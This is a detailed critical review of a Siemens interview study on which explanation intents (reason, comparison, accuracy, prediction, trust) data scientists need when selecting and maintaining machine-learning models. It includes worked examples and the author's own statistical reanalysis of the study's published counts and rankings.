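# What data scientists need from explanations of machine-learning models: the reason, comparison, accuracy, prediction and trust intents

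## Explanations, data scientists and the five intents

Explainable AI is research on how to help people understand and check what AI systems produce. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which software derives a model from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a model can contain millions of numerical parameters, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why it labelled one photograph "defective" and the next one "sound". An explanation is information that accompanies an outcome and is meant to help a person understand or judge it.

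The people who build models need explanations too, and their needs differ from those of a patient or a loan applicant. In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, a study at Siemens, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) sort what data scientists want explanations for into five "explanation intents": reason, comparison, accuracy, prediction and trust.

Before training a model, a data scientist checks the data for missing values, wrong labels, duplicates and groups with too few examples. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that this preparation takes 80% of the time in a machine-learning project. The data scientist then decides what the model should output, how to measure success, and how to hold back some examples for testing. Training usually means trying many configurations, sometimes with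 AutoML, software that searches for and builds models with little human work. Once one of these models is in service, somebody has to notice when its performance drops, find the cause and fix it.

Questions come up at every one of these stages, but most explanation methods address only the last product, the model's individual predictions. This is the main complaint of Paterakis and colleagues, three of whom work at the AutoML company JADBio. They propose a framework in response and did not test it on users, but their map of the workflow is still useful.

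### Why a model with good scores still needs explaining

A high test score does not show how a model arrived at its answers. The model may be right for the wrong reasons, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional changes in its handler's expression and posture.

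Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) give an example from industrial inspection in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Their model compares a photograph of a product, pixel by pixel, with photographs of faultless ones, and flags the product as defective if its photograph is far from even the nearest of them. The model did well, with an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are defective, and recall, the share of defective items that are flagged.) The researchers then broke the model's scores down into the contributions of individual pixels and of coarse and fine image detail. The scores came mostly from the actual defects, but a noticeable part came from fine detail in the irrelevant background.

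So the researchers switched the software that resizes the photographs to a smoother method, which removes that fine detail. A factory might make this change without much thought, and it improves the images. F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. More test photographs prepared in the old way would not have revealed the weakness. The explanation helped the researchers decide where to look, but they needed the resizing experiment to confirm the weakness.

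Sometimes comparing a model's accuracy across data sources is enough to reveal a problem, without an explanation method. In the same paper, a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on scans from one archive, but on scans from the other source its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans. This comparison is possible only if somebody recorded where the scans came from. The explanation method didn't need that record, and it also pointed to a likely cause, text printed on the images.

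Models commonly exploit shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image backgrounds, textures and rare words among them, and notes that average accuracy can stay high while accuracy for some subgroups is unacceptably low. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone is insufficient for safety-critical uses.

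### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a photograph, the result is usually a heat map. One widely used method, LIME, alters the input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those results. Another, SHAP, averages how much the prediction changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the others. Both methods' scores describe the model, so a bright patch on a heat map means that the model used that patch, whether or not it has anything to do with the defect.

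A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would make the model give a different output. For example, the model would have passed this board if the solder joint had been slightly wider. Paterakis and colleagues warn against reading this as advice for the factory, because changing an input can change the model's output without causing anything in the real world.

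Explanations by example present other cases instead of scores. These cases can be typical members of a class, or the training examples that most influenced a particular prediction. Influential training examples are useful for finding wrong labels.

Performance metrics summarise results over many test cases. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most familiar, but it can badly mislead when one class is rare. If 5 boards in 100 are defective, a model that passes every board is 95% accurate but misses every defect. Precision, recall and F1 expose this problem, as does a confusion matrix, which counts each type of error separately. Degen and colleagues count metrics as explanation content. Much of the explainable-AI literature treats them as a separate subject because they do not show how a model reached any answer, but that separation makes little sense for data scientists.

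Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour across a whole data set. Attribution can be local or global. A heat map for one board is local. Shuffling one input across all test cases and measuring how far performance drops gives a global score for that input. Some explanations fall between the two and cover a subgroup, such as all boards from one supplier.

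### Intent, question, content and method

Three decisions come before the choice of an explanation method: the intent, which is why someone wants an explanation; the question they ask for that purpose; and the content, which is the information that would answer the question. The method is the procedure that computes this information. People often skip these decisions and start by naming a method, as in "we need SHAP".

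A data scientist's intent might be to decide whether to rely on a model. They might ask, "Where does the model make mistakes?" Error rates for each type of defect would answer this question, and a confusion matrix is one way to compute them. Intents, questions and answers don't match one to one. The same question could serve someone choosing between two models, and the same error rates could answer several other questions.

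Other authors draw parts of this distinction. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, separate what the people affected by a system want from the approaches meant to provide it, and observe that the literature often leaves unclear how the two connect. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports advice to begin with what a person wants to achieve, and describes work that treats an explanation as the answer to one or more of that person's questions. This idea led to question banks, which list typical user questions about AI systems. Paterakis and colleagues pair questions like these with methods, including counterfactuals for "What small, plausible changes to an instance would lead to a different prediction?" and a calibration curve, among other plots, for "How does the performance look like?"

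Degen and colleagues concentrate on intent and content and say little about methods. They phrase each intent as a question when they interview data scientists, so their work does not fully separate those two levels.

### Two meanings of "outcome"

In most research on explainable AI, the outcome is a model's prediction, such as that a board is defective. Degen and colleagues imagine a future system that generates and maintains models with little human help, and they use "outcome" for what this system would recommend to the data scientist. The recommendation can be a combination of data set, model and model parameters. Once a model is in service, it can also be a repair, which they call a responsive action, such as adding the viscosity of the solder paste as an input to a model whose F1 score has dropped.

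With that meaning of "outcome", the five intents are as follows.

- Reason: to understand why the system identified an outcome.
- Comparison: to understand why one outcome is better or worse than another.
- Accuracy: to evaluate how accurate the identified outcome is.
- Prediction: to predict how effective the outcome will be in future use.
- Trust: to trust the outcome.

The change of meaning affects which explanations are relevant. A heat map or something similar can answer "Why this outcome?" when the outcome is a verdict on one board, but when the outcome is a recommended model, the explanation has to show the list of candidates and the rule that ranked them. Evidence that heat maps help people understand single predictions is therefore only indirectly relevant to the reason intent as Degen and colleagues define it.

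The Siemens prediction intent concerns how well a chosen model or repair will work once it is in use. It is the easiest of the five to misread because researchers elsewhere in the field test how well people understand a model by having them guess its output on a new input, an ability known as simulatability. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) includes this test among the ways to measure a user's mental model. A data scientist might guess every output of a simple model and still have no idea whether it will keep working after a change of camera. A long trial on the factory floor could also support a good forecast for a model whose individual outputs nobody can guess.

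### A worked example: two models for inspecting circuit boards

Degen and colleagues illustrated their imagined system with mock-up screens for a factory that inspects printed circuit boards by camera. The data scientist enters targets, including 85% accuracy and an inference time (the time a model needs to process an input) of 300 milliseconds. They also enter limits: at least 75% accuracy and an inference time of at most 500 milliseconds. The two candidates, scoring rule and test results below are invented.

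| | Accuracy | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 300 ms |
| Limit | at least 75% | at most 500 ms |
| Model A | 91% | 420 ms |
| Model B | 82% | 180 ms |

Both models stay within the limits, and each misses one target. The system recommends model B.

For the reason intent, the data scientist needs to know how the system ranks models. Suppose it divides each model's accuracy by the target accuracy, divides the target time by the model's time, and averages the two results. Model A gets 107% and 71%, an average of 89%. Model B gets 96% and 167%, an average of 132%. B ranks first because it is faster, and A would rank first only if accuracy carried more than about 90% of the weight. A data scientist who knows this can object to the ranking rule, but could not learn it from a heat map of a circuit board.

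To compare models, a data scientist needs the figures behind the averages. Over 1,000 boards, A makes 90 errors and takes seven minutes, while B makes 180 errors and takes three. The averages, 132% and 89%, make B look far better, but B is wrong twice as often, and a factory with time to spare might well prefer A. The data scientist would also want to know which errors each model makes, since a missed defect usually costs more than a false alarm.

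For the accuracy intent, a data scientist should first ask about the test set. If it held only 100 boards, the usual 95% margin of error around B's 82% would be about 7.5 percentage points either way, which puts the bottom of the range just below the 75% limit. With 1,000 boards, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points. The share of defective boards also matters. If it were 5%, the model that passes every board would be more accurate than both candidates, which is a good reason for the mock-up to include targets for precision and F1. The intent itself is somewhat ambiguous, because "the accuracy of the outcome" could mean the recommended model's error rate or whether recommending that model was correct. In their own analysis of the task, Degen and colleagues answer the accuracy question with the model's combined score on all objectives, which fits the second reading better.

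The prediction intent concerns how the models will perform in next year's production. The factory will replace lamps and change suppliers, and dust will settle on the lens. Suppose a simulated production run with dimmer lighting cuts A's accuracy to 80% and B's only to 81%. A is no longer more accurate, so the case for B no longer depends on how much anyone values speed. The data scientist learns this without being able to predict either model's output for the next board.

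Trust depends on all of this and on things it does not cover, such as who labelled the boards and how closely the simulation resembles the real line. Feature attribution is useful here. If B's heat maps highlight a date stamp in the corner of the photograph instead of the solder joints, the data scientist should reject the recommendation, whatever its score. The definition does not quite allow for rejection. Degen and colleagues write that the explanation should help the data scientist "to trust the identified outcome", and a persuasive defence of a bad model would meet that standard. A separate statement that they put to participants is better, because it concerns a confident decision "to select (or not to select)" a candidate.

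## How the five intents were derived from data scientists' tasks

Degen and colleagues derived the five intents while working out what an imagined model-building system, which they called "futuristic", should explain to data scientists. Since the system had no users to observe, they reasoned from the tasks it would leave to a data scientist, listed the information each task seemed to require, and asked twelve practitioners to criticise the result.

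### Tasks and set questions

The research team consisted of two data scientists and a specialist in human-centred AI, the study of how people work with AI systems. They began by listing a data scientist's two goals. The more important is to provide a model that meets its objectives, and the other is to do so within the project's time, budget and resources. A data scientist pursues these goals through three tasks: setting the objectives, selecting one of the candidate models that the system proposes, and maintaining the model once it is in service.

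The team decided that setting objectives needs no explanation, because the system has not yet produced an outcome. For each of the other two tasks, they answered the same four questions about what a data scientist would need to know. The table summarizes their answers.

| Question | Selecting a model | Maintaining a model |
|---|---|---|
| How did the system determine the outcome? | It found the candidates that meet the objectives, scored each one, sorted them and took the highest. | It ranked the symptoms and took the top one, then did the same for that symptom's root causes and for the repairs. |
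| Why this outcome? | It has the highest combined score and complies with the objectives. | It ranked highest. |
| Is the outcome valid? | Look at the combined score. | Examine how effective the selected repairs are. |
| How effective will it be in future use? | Look at "future data similarity". | Look at future data similarity and at how often the repair worked in similar situations. |

For selecting a model, the first three answers all rely on the combined score. The system picks the candidate with the highest score, gives that score as the reason, and offers it again as evidence that the pick is valid. In the circuit-board example, the 132% that put model B first would also have to show that B should be first. A data scientist who doubted the scoring rule would therefore learn nothing from the third answer. The fourth answer, future data similarity, does add information, although Degen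 and colleagues do not define the term. Presumably it measures how closely the data in future use will resemble the data used to build the model.

In the paper's main text, the third question is about the "validity" of the outcome, but in the appendix it is about the outcome's "accuracy". The accuracy intent appears to come from this question, which may explain why the intent's meaning is ambiguous.

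### The diagrams

The Siemens team then drew two diagrams, one for each task, and called them "mental models for explanations". Each diagram lists the information that someone in a particular role should receive for that task. The term "mental model" usually refers to something in a person's head, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes as well-developed knowledge about a system that helps the person interpret and predict what the system does. Researchers typically learn about this knowledge through structured interviews. The team drew the first versions of its diagrams before interviewing any participants, so they were proposals and not records of how the participants think.

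The diagram for selecting a model started with the objectives, then showed each candidate's results in testing and in a "production-like environment", and ended with a ranking that combined the two. The maintenance diagram started with a symptom, such as a falling F1 score, then showed its possible root causes and the repairs. It ranked the repairs by past cases, by simulation and by both together.

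These diagrams contain much that is not in the answers to the four questions, including confusion matrices and the simulated production runs. Degen and colleagues do not explain how they got from the answers to the diagrams. The two data scientists on the team probably filled the gaps from experience, which is sensible, but it means the four questions were only one source of the content.

### The first interview study

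The team recruited twelve Siemens employees through their own contacts, seven in the United States and five in Germany. The participants had between 3 and 36 years of industrial experience with machine learning. All had selected data and trained, tested and fine-tuned models, and ten had integrated or deployed them. Only seven had maintained a model, so the other five commented on the maintenance diagram without having done the task.

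The interviews took place by video between 22 August and 9 December 2024 and lasted 60 to 120 minutes. The human-centred AI specialist introduced the imagined system and the first diagram, then asked what was missing, what was unnecessary and how the participant would rearrange the rest. The participant also rated a statement that the content would help a data scientist make a confident decision. The specialist then repeated these steps for the second diagram. The team's two data scientists joined every interview to answer technical questions. This was practical, but people may be less critical of a colleague's diagram when the colleague is on the call.

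Afterwards, the three researchers separately entered the answers into a spreadsheet. They went through the entries together in a workshop using open coding, which means they created categories as they read instead of fixing them in advance. They then agreed on what to change.

Most participants wanted the objectives box to hold more than objectives. The most common specific request, made by five of them, was to separate constraints from objectives. Constraints (the limits in the circuit-board example) rule out candidates, and objectives (the targets) help rank the rest. With a single list of "objectives", the data scientist could not tell whether a missing model had ranked too low or had failed to meet a constraint.

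Other requests concerned the data. Four participants wanted details of the data set, such as how balanced it is and whether it includes synthetic data. Two wanted to see the raw data and the preprocessing (the cleaning and conversion done before training). The revised diagram includes all of this, so it covers the period before training as well as the results. One participant also asked for data governance, the rules on who may use the data and how. Degen and colleagues do not mention this in their description of the revised diagram, and they do not explain why.

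Three participants wanted to see results while the system was still searching, so that they could drop unpromising candidates. One of them also wanted to adjust the inputs based on those results. Another participant asked the team to point out any differences between a model's results in testing and in simulated production. This is useful because if a model does well in testing but badly in simulation, the simulation probably includes conditions that are missing from the test set.

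For maintenance, one participant wanted the system to group recurring symptoms into patterns, such as the F1 score dropping every Monday from 6 to 9 a.m. on one industrial computer or on three. A pattern like that suggests a cause in the factory's routine, which a single alarm would not. Another participant wanted to know the cost of a repair, the expected downtime and the cost of doing nothing.

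### The causal chain

The revised maintenance diagram ends with a causal chain that runs from context to symptom, causal factors, immediate action, repair and projected result. In the team's mock-up of this chain, the F1 score of a model that checks solder paste has fallen from 61% to 37%, below the threshold of 50%. The suggested cause is a change of solder paste. The recommended immediate action is to take the model offline, and the recommended repair is to add the paste's viscosity as an input. The projected F1 score after the repair is up to 89%.

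Degen and colleagues list the need for a "causal story" among their findings and write that the study confirms it, but the first study gives little support for this. Only one participant is recorded asking for the causal chain, and the team's first maintenance diagram already ran from symptom to cause to repair. *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?* (Degen, Budnik and colleagues, 2023), a study with ten participants about a role that monitors many AI systems in factories, had already used a causal chain as its assumed mental model. Its mock-up had the same change of solder paste and the same fall from 61% to 37%. The participants in 2024 may well have liked the idea, but they were reacting to something the researchers already held and did not come up with it independently.

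Degen and colleagues warn that the causal links in the chain are only assertions. Two neighbouring steps might have no causal connection, so the data scientist has to check. In the mock-up, the paste changed shortly before the score fell, but the lighting might have changed then too.

### From four questions to five intents

In the first study, participants commented on the content of explanations but were not asked what they wanted explanations for. The five intents appear only in the second study, in January 2025, and by then the list was fixed. Participants could reject intents and rank the others, but they were not asked to add any.

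Degen and colleagues write only that they "have distinguished five different explanation intents", without saying why four questions became five intents or why they chose these five. Degen's earlier studies of other roles, with various co-authors, may help explain the choice. In those studies, they named the qualities that explanations should support. In 2024, Degen and Budnik used four for system testers: understandability, validatability, predictability and trustworthiness. The table matches the lists by name and apparent meaning.

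| Purpose | Model managers (2023) | System testers (2024) | Data scientists: set questions | Data scientists: intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the outcome | Understandability | Understandability | How; why | Reason |
| Compare outcomes | – | – | – | Comparison |
| Check the outcome | – | Validatability | Validity (or accuracy) | Accuracy |
| Foresee its effect | – | Predictability | Future effectiveness | Prediction |
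| Trust it | Trustworthiness | Trustworthiness | – | Trust |
| Act on it | Actionability | – | – | – |
| Check that the action worked | Action efficacy | – | – | – |

Seen this way, the four set questions cover the first three qualities from the system-tester study, with understandability split into "how" and "why". Trustworthiness had no set question but reappeared as the trust intent, and only the comparison intent is new. Degen and colleagues do not describe the list's origin this way, but this is the simplest account of it. If it is right, the five intents come more from the group's previous studies than from anything the twelve data scientists said.

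Comparison suits the task, since a data scientist choosing between several candidates will want to know how they differ. In their review of earlier research, Degen and colleagues also mention contrastive explanations, which are explanations of why one thing happened and not another. Either the task or the earlier research could be the reason comparison was added.

"How" and "why" need different answers when a data scientist wants to check the procedure. They might ask how many configurations the system tried, whether it stopped the search early, or whether any test examples ended up in the training data. "It had the highest score" answers none of these questions. "How" might have seemed redundant because, in the team's own answers, "how" ends with taking the highest score and "why" says that the score was highest. The revised diagram still includes some of the relevant information, such as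 the ranking mechanism and the progress of the search, but no intent is specifically about that information.

The loss of actionability may matter more. The model-manager study presented it as a new explanation quality and asked participants which parts of the mock-up best helped them to initiate a response. It may have been dropped because the response in the data-scientist study is itself the outcome to be explained. Explaining the recommendation is enough if it is acceptable, but when none of the candidates is good enough, the data scientist needs to know what to do next, such as which target to relax or what data to collect. The participant who wanted to adjust the inputs after seeing interim results had this kind of need, which none of the five intents describes well.

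The five intents also omit action efficacy, which in 2023 meant checking whether a repair had worked. The prediction intent covers only the forecast made before the repair. A maintenance system needs both, because comparing its forecasts with what happened is the most direct way to test them.

### Do set questions ensure complete coverage?

Degen and colleagues make two claims about their method that go beyond their evidence. One is that standardised questions "ensure complete coverage of explanation needs". They relate the idea to question banks and argue that a fixed set saves time, because nobody has to invent questions for each new study, and removes some subjectivity. The time saving is plausible, but the choice of the four questions is still subjective, and so are the answers, which came from the team itself.

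The team's own results are evidence that the four questions were incomplete. After the team had answered all four, participants still named much that was missing, including constraints, data-set details, raw data and preprocessing. Even if the questions were fine and the answers too thin, the questions do not ensure coverage. A full answer to "how" would have included preprocessing, so the result depends on who answers. The team later added comparison and trust, which suggests that they also thought four questions were too few.

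The decision to exempt the first task also looks doubtful. Data scientists usually revise their objectives, and the team's own description of the task says that the data scientist "(re)defines" them. Someone about to lower an accuracy target needs to know why no candidate reached it. The team asked none of the four questions about this task, so they could not have revealed this need.

The researchers did not test the claim, which would have required comparing the four questions with another method. For example, they could have asked one group of data scientists the set questions and another to describe their needs freely, then counted what each group missed. The set questions do ensure consistency, because the same four are asked about every task.

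### Did revision improve the diagrams?

Degen and colleagues' other claim is that revising the diagrams "increases significantly" their quality. They base this on comparing the content before and after revision. They did not measure quality, and "significantly" does not refer to a statistical test.

The diagram for selecting a model grew from 8 boxes to 12, and the one for maintenance grew from 10 to 16, including four boxes of inputs that it now shares with the other diagram. Although the interviewer asked every participant what was unnecessary, the paper reports no request to remove anything. That is unsurprising, since extra content has no downside for a participant in an interview. At work, a data scientist would need time to read it, and a longer diagram could be worse for somebody with a broken model and a stopped production line. Degen and colleagues recognise that the content is complex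 and suggest arranging it in sequences and hierarchies, so that users see the overall picture first.

It is also unclear whether twelve interviews were enough to find what was missing. The team chose that number in advance, citing research on how many interviews it takes before new ideas stop appearing, but they do not report whether they reached that point. Many of the suggestions were each made by only one participant, so a thirteenth interview might well have produced more.

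The same twelve participants rated the first diagrams in 2024 and the revised ones in 2025. Degen and colleagues report only the second set of ratings, which were favourable, so readers cannot tell whether the ratings rose. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had slightly reworded the statements and added mock-up screens, and the participants were judging diagrams that included their own suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that using the same people twice probably biased the second study.

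They propose usability tests as a next step, to check whether the content is effective in use. A usability test of the claim about revision would need two groups of data scientists who had seen neither version. One group would get the content of the old diagram and the other the content of the new one, and both would choose between models whose later performance the researchers already knew. If revision improved the diagram, the second group should choose better models, or equally good ones in less time.

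## What twelve data scientists chose and ranked

In January 2025, Degen and colleagues showed the revised diagrams to the same twelve data scientists to learn which content serves which intent, and which intents data scientists value. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and again took place by video, with the whole research team on the call.

The specialist showed participants the diagram for selecting a model and screenshots of the mock-up, then asked five questions in random order. Each question was about one intent. For trust, the question was which content helps the data scientist to trust an outcome. Participants could pick several kinds of content for each question. They then rated how well the content would support a confident decision, and did the same for the maintenance diagram. At the end, they named any intents that had no value for them and ranked the rest.

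### Choices for selecting a model

The diagram for selecting a model, which the paper also calls generating a model, has five groups of content. "Inputs" covers the task, the factory environment, the constraints and the objectives. "Training and test details" covers everything from the raw data to the confusion matrix. "Simulation details" covers the simulated production run and the cases in it. The "combined description" merges each candidate model's test and simulation results and lists its strengths and weaknesses. The "ranked list" ranks the candidates, shows which constraints and objectives each one met, and describes the ranking mechanism. The table shows how many of the twelve participants picked each group for each intent.

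| Content | Reason | Comparison | Accuracy | Prediction | Trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Training and test details | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| Simulation details | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Combined description | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 31 |
| Ranked list | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 36 |
| Total | 31 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 29 | 126 |

Participants chose the ranked list most often, 36 times out of a possible 60 (twelve people for each of five intents). On average, a participant picked about two of the five groups per question.

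Participants' choices were most evenly spread for prediction. A simulated production run is meant to forecast how a model will do in the factory, but only four participants picked it for prediction, while six picked it for trust. Those who didn't pick it for prediction may have doubted that a simulator could forecast much, or assumed, correctly, that the ranking already included its results.

The data scientists made few choices for accuracy in both tasks, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. For the other four intents, the interviewer asked what content "helps the data scientist", but for accuracy the interviewer asked what content "do you need". People can find something helpful without needing it.

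### Choices for maintaining a model

In the maintenance task, the outcome is a recommended repair. The diagram has seven groups, and the mock-up shows what some of them would contain. The repair in the mock-up is to add the solder paste's viscosity to the model's inputs, with a confidence level of 92%. The evidence consists of 18 past cases, 15 of which support the repair, and 256 conclusive simulations, 238 of which support it. Pooling all 274 gives 92%, so the confidence level appears to come almost entirely from the simulations. A data scientist who distrusts the simulator would need to see the past cases separately, and the diagram does show them separately.

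| Content | Reason | Comparison | Accuracy | Prediction | Trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Symptom | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Ranked causes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Past cases for each repair | 8 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 32 |
| Simulations of each repair | 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Ranked repairs | 7 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 41 |
| Causal chain | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
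| Total | 30 | 39 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 153 |

The ranked list came first again, with 41 of a possible 60 choices. Past cases and simulations followed almost level. (The paper's text puts the ranked causes third, but its table has the simulations there.)

Eleven participants picked the ranked repairs for prediction, while only five had picked the ranked models. This is probably because the group for repairs includes forecasts of repair time, downtime and the effect on the objectives, while the group for models includes no forecasts. So the counts depend partly on how the team divided the content into groups.

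The causal chain received seven choices, and only one was for the reason intent. These counts do not support the paper's finding that explanations should tell a causal story. However, the chain summarises material from the other groups, so participants who had already picked those may have seen no point in adding it. They may also have liked it as a way to arrange the screen, which the questions did not ask about.

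### The ranked list is close to the outcome

When the system recommends a model, the outcome is the top row of the ranked list. In the mock-up, the other rows show that the best model is well ahead, achieving 132% of its objectives against 108% for the runner-up and 69% for the last. The group also includes the ranking mechanism, which is an explanation in the full sense, and the mock-up has a link labelled "How is the ranking calculated?" But participants who wanted only the mechanism made the same choice as those who wanted only the list, so the 36 choices don't show which of the two people wanted.

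The overlap between output and explanation is worse for the maintenance task. The team describes the task's output as "ranked responsive actions", and the group that participants most often picked as an explanation has almost the same name. Degen and colleagues define an explanation as content that the user receives in addition to the outcome. By that definition, the list of repairs alone is not an explanation, but the descriptions and projections attached to it are.

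It makes sense that people want to see the recommendation and its alternatives first. A list of alternatives directly answers the comparison intent, but its popularity is little evidence of what else a data scientist would need to know for the reason or trust intents. The team could have found out by offering the list, the mechanism and the projections as separate choices.

### Do different intents need different content?

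If the five intents are useful for designing explanations, they should call for different content. Otherwise a designer could provide one screen for all five. Degen and colleagues name the most popular content for each intent, but they report only counts and averages and ran no significance tests. The check below and the two later checks on the rankings are new calculations from their published figures.

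Of the 126 choices, 36 were for the ranked list of models and 31 were made under the reason intent. If people's choice of content did not depend on the intent, they would be expected to choose the ranked list under reason 8.9 times (31 × 36 / 126). They chose it 11 times.

A chi-squared test makes this comparison for every cell of the table. It squares the gap between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. A large sum means the pattern would be surprising if intent made no difference. The threshold for "large" depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the row and column totals are fixed. If intent made no difference, the sum should average about that number.

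| Task | Chi-squared sum | Degrees of freedom | Probability of a sum at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a model | 8.7 | 16 | 0.93 |
| Maintaining a model | 12.3 | 24 | 0.98 |

Both sums are well below what chance would produce on average. The tables therefore do not show that different intents need different content.

This is only a rough guide, because the data violate the test's assumptions. According to McHugh's guide to the test, each person must contribute to only one cell, but here each participant made about ten choices in the first table and thirteen in the second. Someone who likes ranked lists may pick them for every intent, and nobody can pick the same content twice for one intent. Such dependence between choices can hide a real pattern. In a textbook example by Navarro and Foxcroft, fifty people each choose four playing cards, and everyone takes one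 of each suit. The totals are equal, so the test detects no pattern, although the choices are far from random. The expected count is also below 5, a common minimum, in 14 of the 25 cells for selecting a model and 22 of the 35 for maintenance. A proper test would need each participant's individual choices, which the paper does not give.

The largest gap between individual cells is for the ranked list of models, which eleven people picked for reason and only four for accuracy. The two tables allow 120 such comparisons between pairs of intents, so a few large gaps are to be expected, even though this one would be hard to attribute to chance on its own. The gap did not recur in the maintenance task, where seven people picked the ranked repairs for reason and eight for accuracy.

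The intents could also call for different items within the same group. "Training and test details", for example, contains both the raw data and the confusion matrix. One participant might choose it for reason because of the raw data, and another for accuracy because of the confusion matrix, but the table would show the same choice. So the study does not show whether the intents need different content.

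### Which intents participants rejected

Six of the twelve participants said that one of the intents had no value for them. Three named accuracy, two named trust and one named prediction. Nobody named reason or comparison.

The paper gives reasons for four of these six exclusions. One participant rejected accuracy because the "intent is not clear", which is a fair complaint because the word is so ambiguous. Another said that accuracy "will be determined later in the life cycle", probably thinking of the model's results once it was in use. These comments suggest that the team should have worded the intent better, not that data scientists don't care about errors.

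Of the two participants who objected to trust, one said the matter was "more about understanding than trust", and the other called it "an objective task". On this view, a data scientist examines the evidence and decides, and trust is at most a result. If so, trust is not a separate purpose that needs its own content. The counts partly fit this view, since participants spread their choices for trust fairly evenly over the groups in both tasks, as if trust depended on a bit of everything. But ten participants kept trust on the list, and three of them ranked it first.

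### How participants ranked the intents

The table shows how often participants gave each intent each rank, where 1 is the most important. The last column is not in the paper.

| Intent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Excluded | Mean rank | Rank sum, counting exclusions as 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 26 |
| Prediction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 36 |
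| Comparison | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 35 |
| Trust | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 44 |

The reason intent had the best mean rank, and nobody put it last. One participant called understanding the reason "fundamental", and another saw it as the starting point for improving a model. A participant who put prediction first disagreed: "I don't care why it works if it works." That position is defensible for someone choosing a model for a factory, provided the forecast is good.

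One of the two data scientists who ranked comparison first said that "numbers should speak" and that all other explanations build on the comparison. This is consistent with the same person's earlier rejection of trust on the grounds that the task was objective.

Trust and comparison have the same mean rank, 2.9, but their ranks were distributed very differently. Half the participants put comparison third. Five participants put trust first or second, and the other seven put it fourth or fifth or rejected it.

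Some of the split may come from participants understanding "outcome" differently. In this study it means the recommended model or repair, but one participant who put trust first said it is important "to trust the output of a model", which is a single prediction. A data scientist can trust a recommendation to use a model without trusting every prediction it makes, for example when the model is wrong on one board in ten but the alternatives are worse.

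The data scientists also ranked the intents only once, after both tasks, so the ranking can't show whether their priorities changed from one task to the other. Someone might care most about comparison when choosing among fourteen candidates and most about prediction when a production line is down.

Another problem with the published mean ranks is that they leave out the people who rejected an intent. Accuracy's 3.2 is the average of nine people's ranks and omits the three who saw no value in it. In the table, each of the first four places occurs twelve times and fifth place only six times, so the six people who rejected an intent must each have rejected exactly one and ranked the other four. They can be included in the means by putting the intent they rejected in their empty fifth place.

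If exclusions are counted as fifth place, the rank sums are 26 for reason, 35 for comparison, 36 for prediction, 39 for trust and 44 for accuracy. Reason stays first and accuracy stays last, but accuracy falls further behind. Comparison moves ahead of prediction by one point, which is too little to mean anything.

The Friedman test checks whether the whole order could be due to chance. If the participants had no shared preference, each intent's sum should be near 36, and the test measures how far the sums depart from this. The test statistic, as given in the manual of the numerical software maker NAG, is the sum of the squared gaps from 36 multiplied by 12/(nk(k + 1)), where n is the number of people and k the number of intents. The gaps are −10, −1, 8, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 174. With twelve people and five intents, the multiplier is 1/30, so the result is 5.8.

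With 4 degrees of freedom, people with no shared preference would produce a result at least this large about 21% of the time (p ≈ 0.21). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. So the order of the intents, including reason's first place, could be due to chance. Kendall's W, a related measure of agreement, is only 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

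The reason intent may well matter most to data scientists, but a study of twelve people is too small to establish that, or to show that they value all five intents equally. The same pattern of ranks from twenty people would have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Ratings of the content

Participants also rated whether the content would help a data scientist decide confidently whether to select a model. Four strongly agreed, seven agreed and one was neutral. The ratings for repairs had the same distribution. Agreement by eleven of the twelve participants in each task was the study's most favourable result.

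The data scientists' comments were more guarded. One participant would still check the data set for errors. Another was not sure "whether the ranked results and metrics test the right things", and more content of the same kind would not resolve that doubt. A third wanted to see causal connections, such as between the inputs and the models the system generated.

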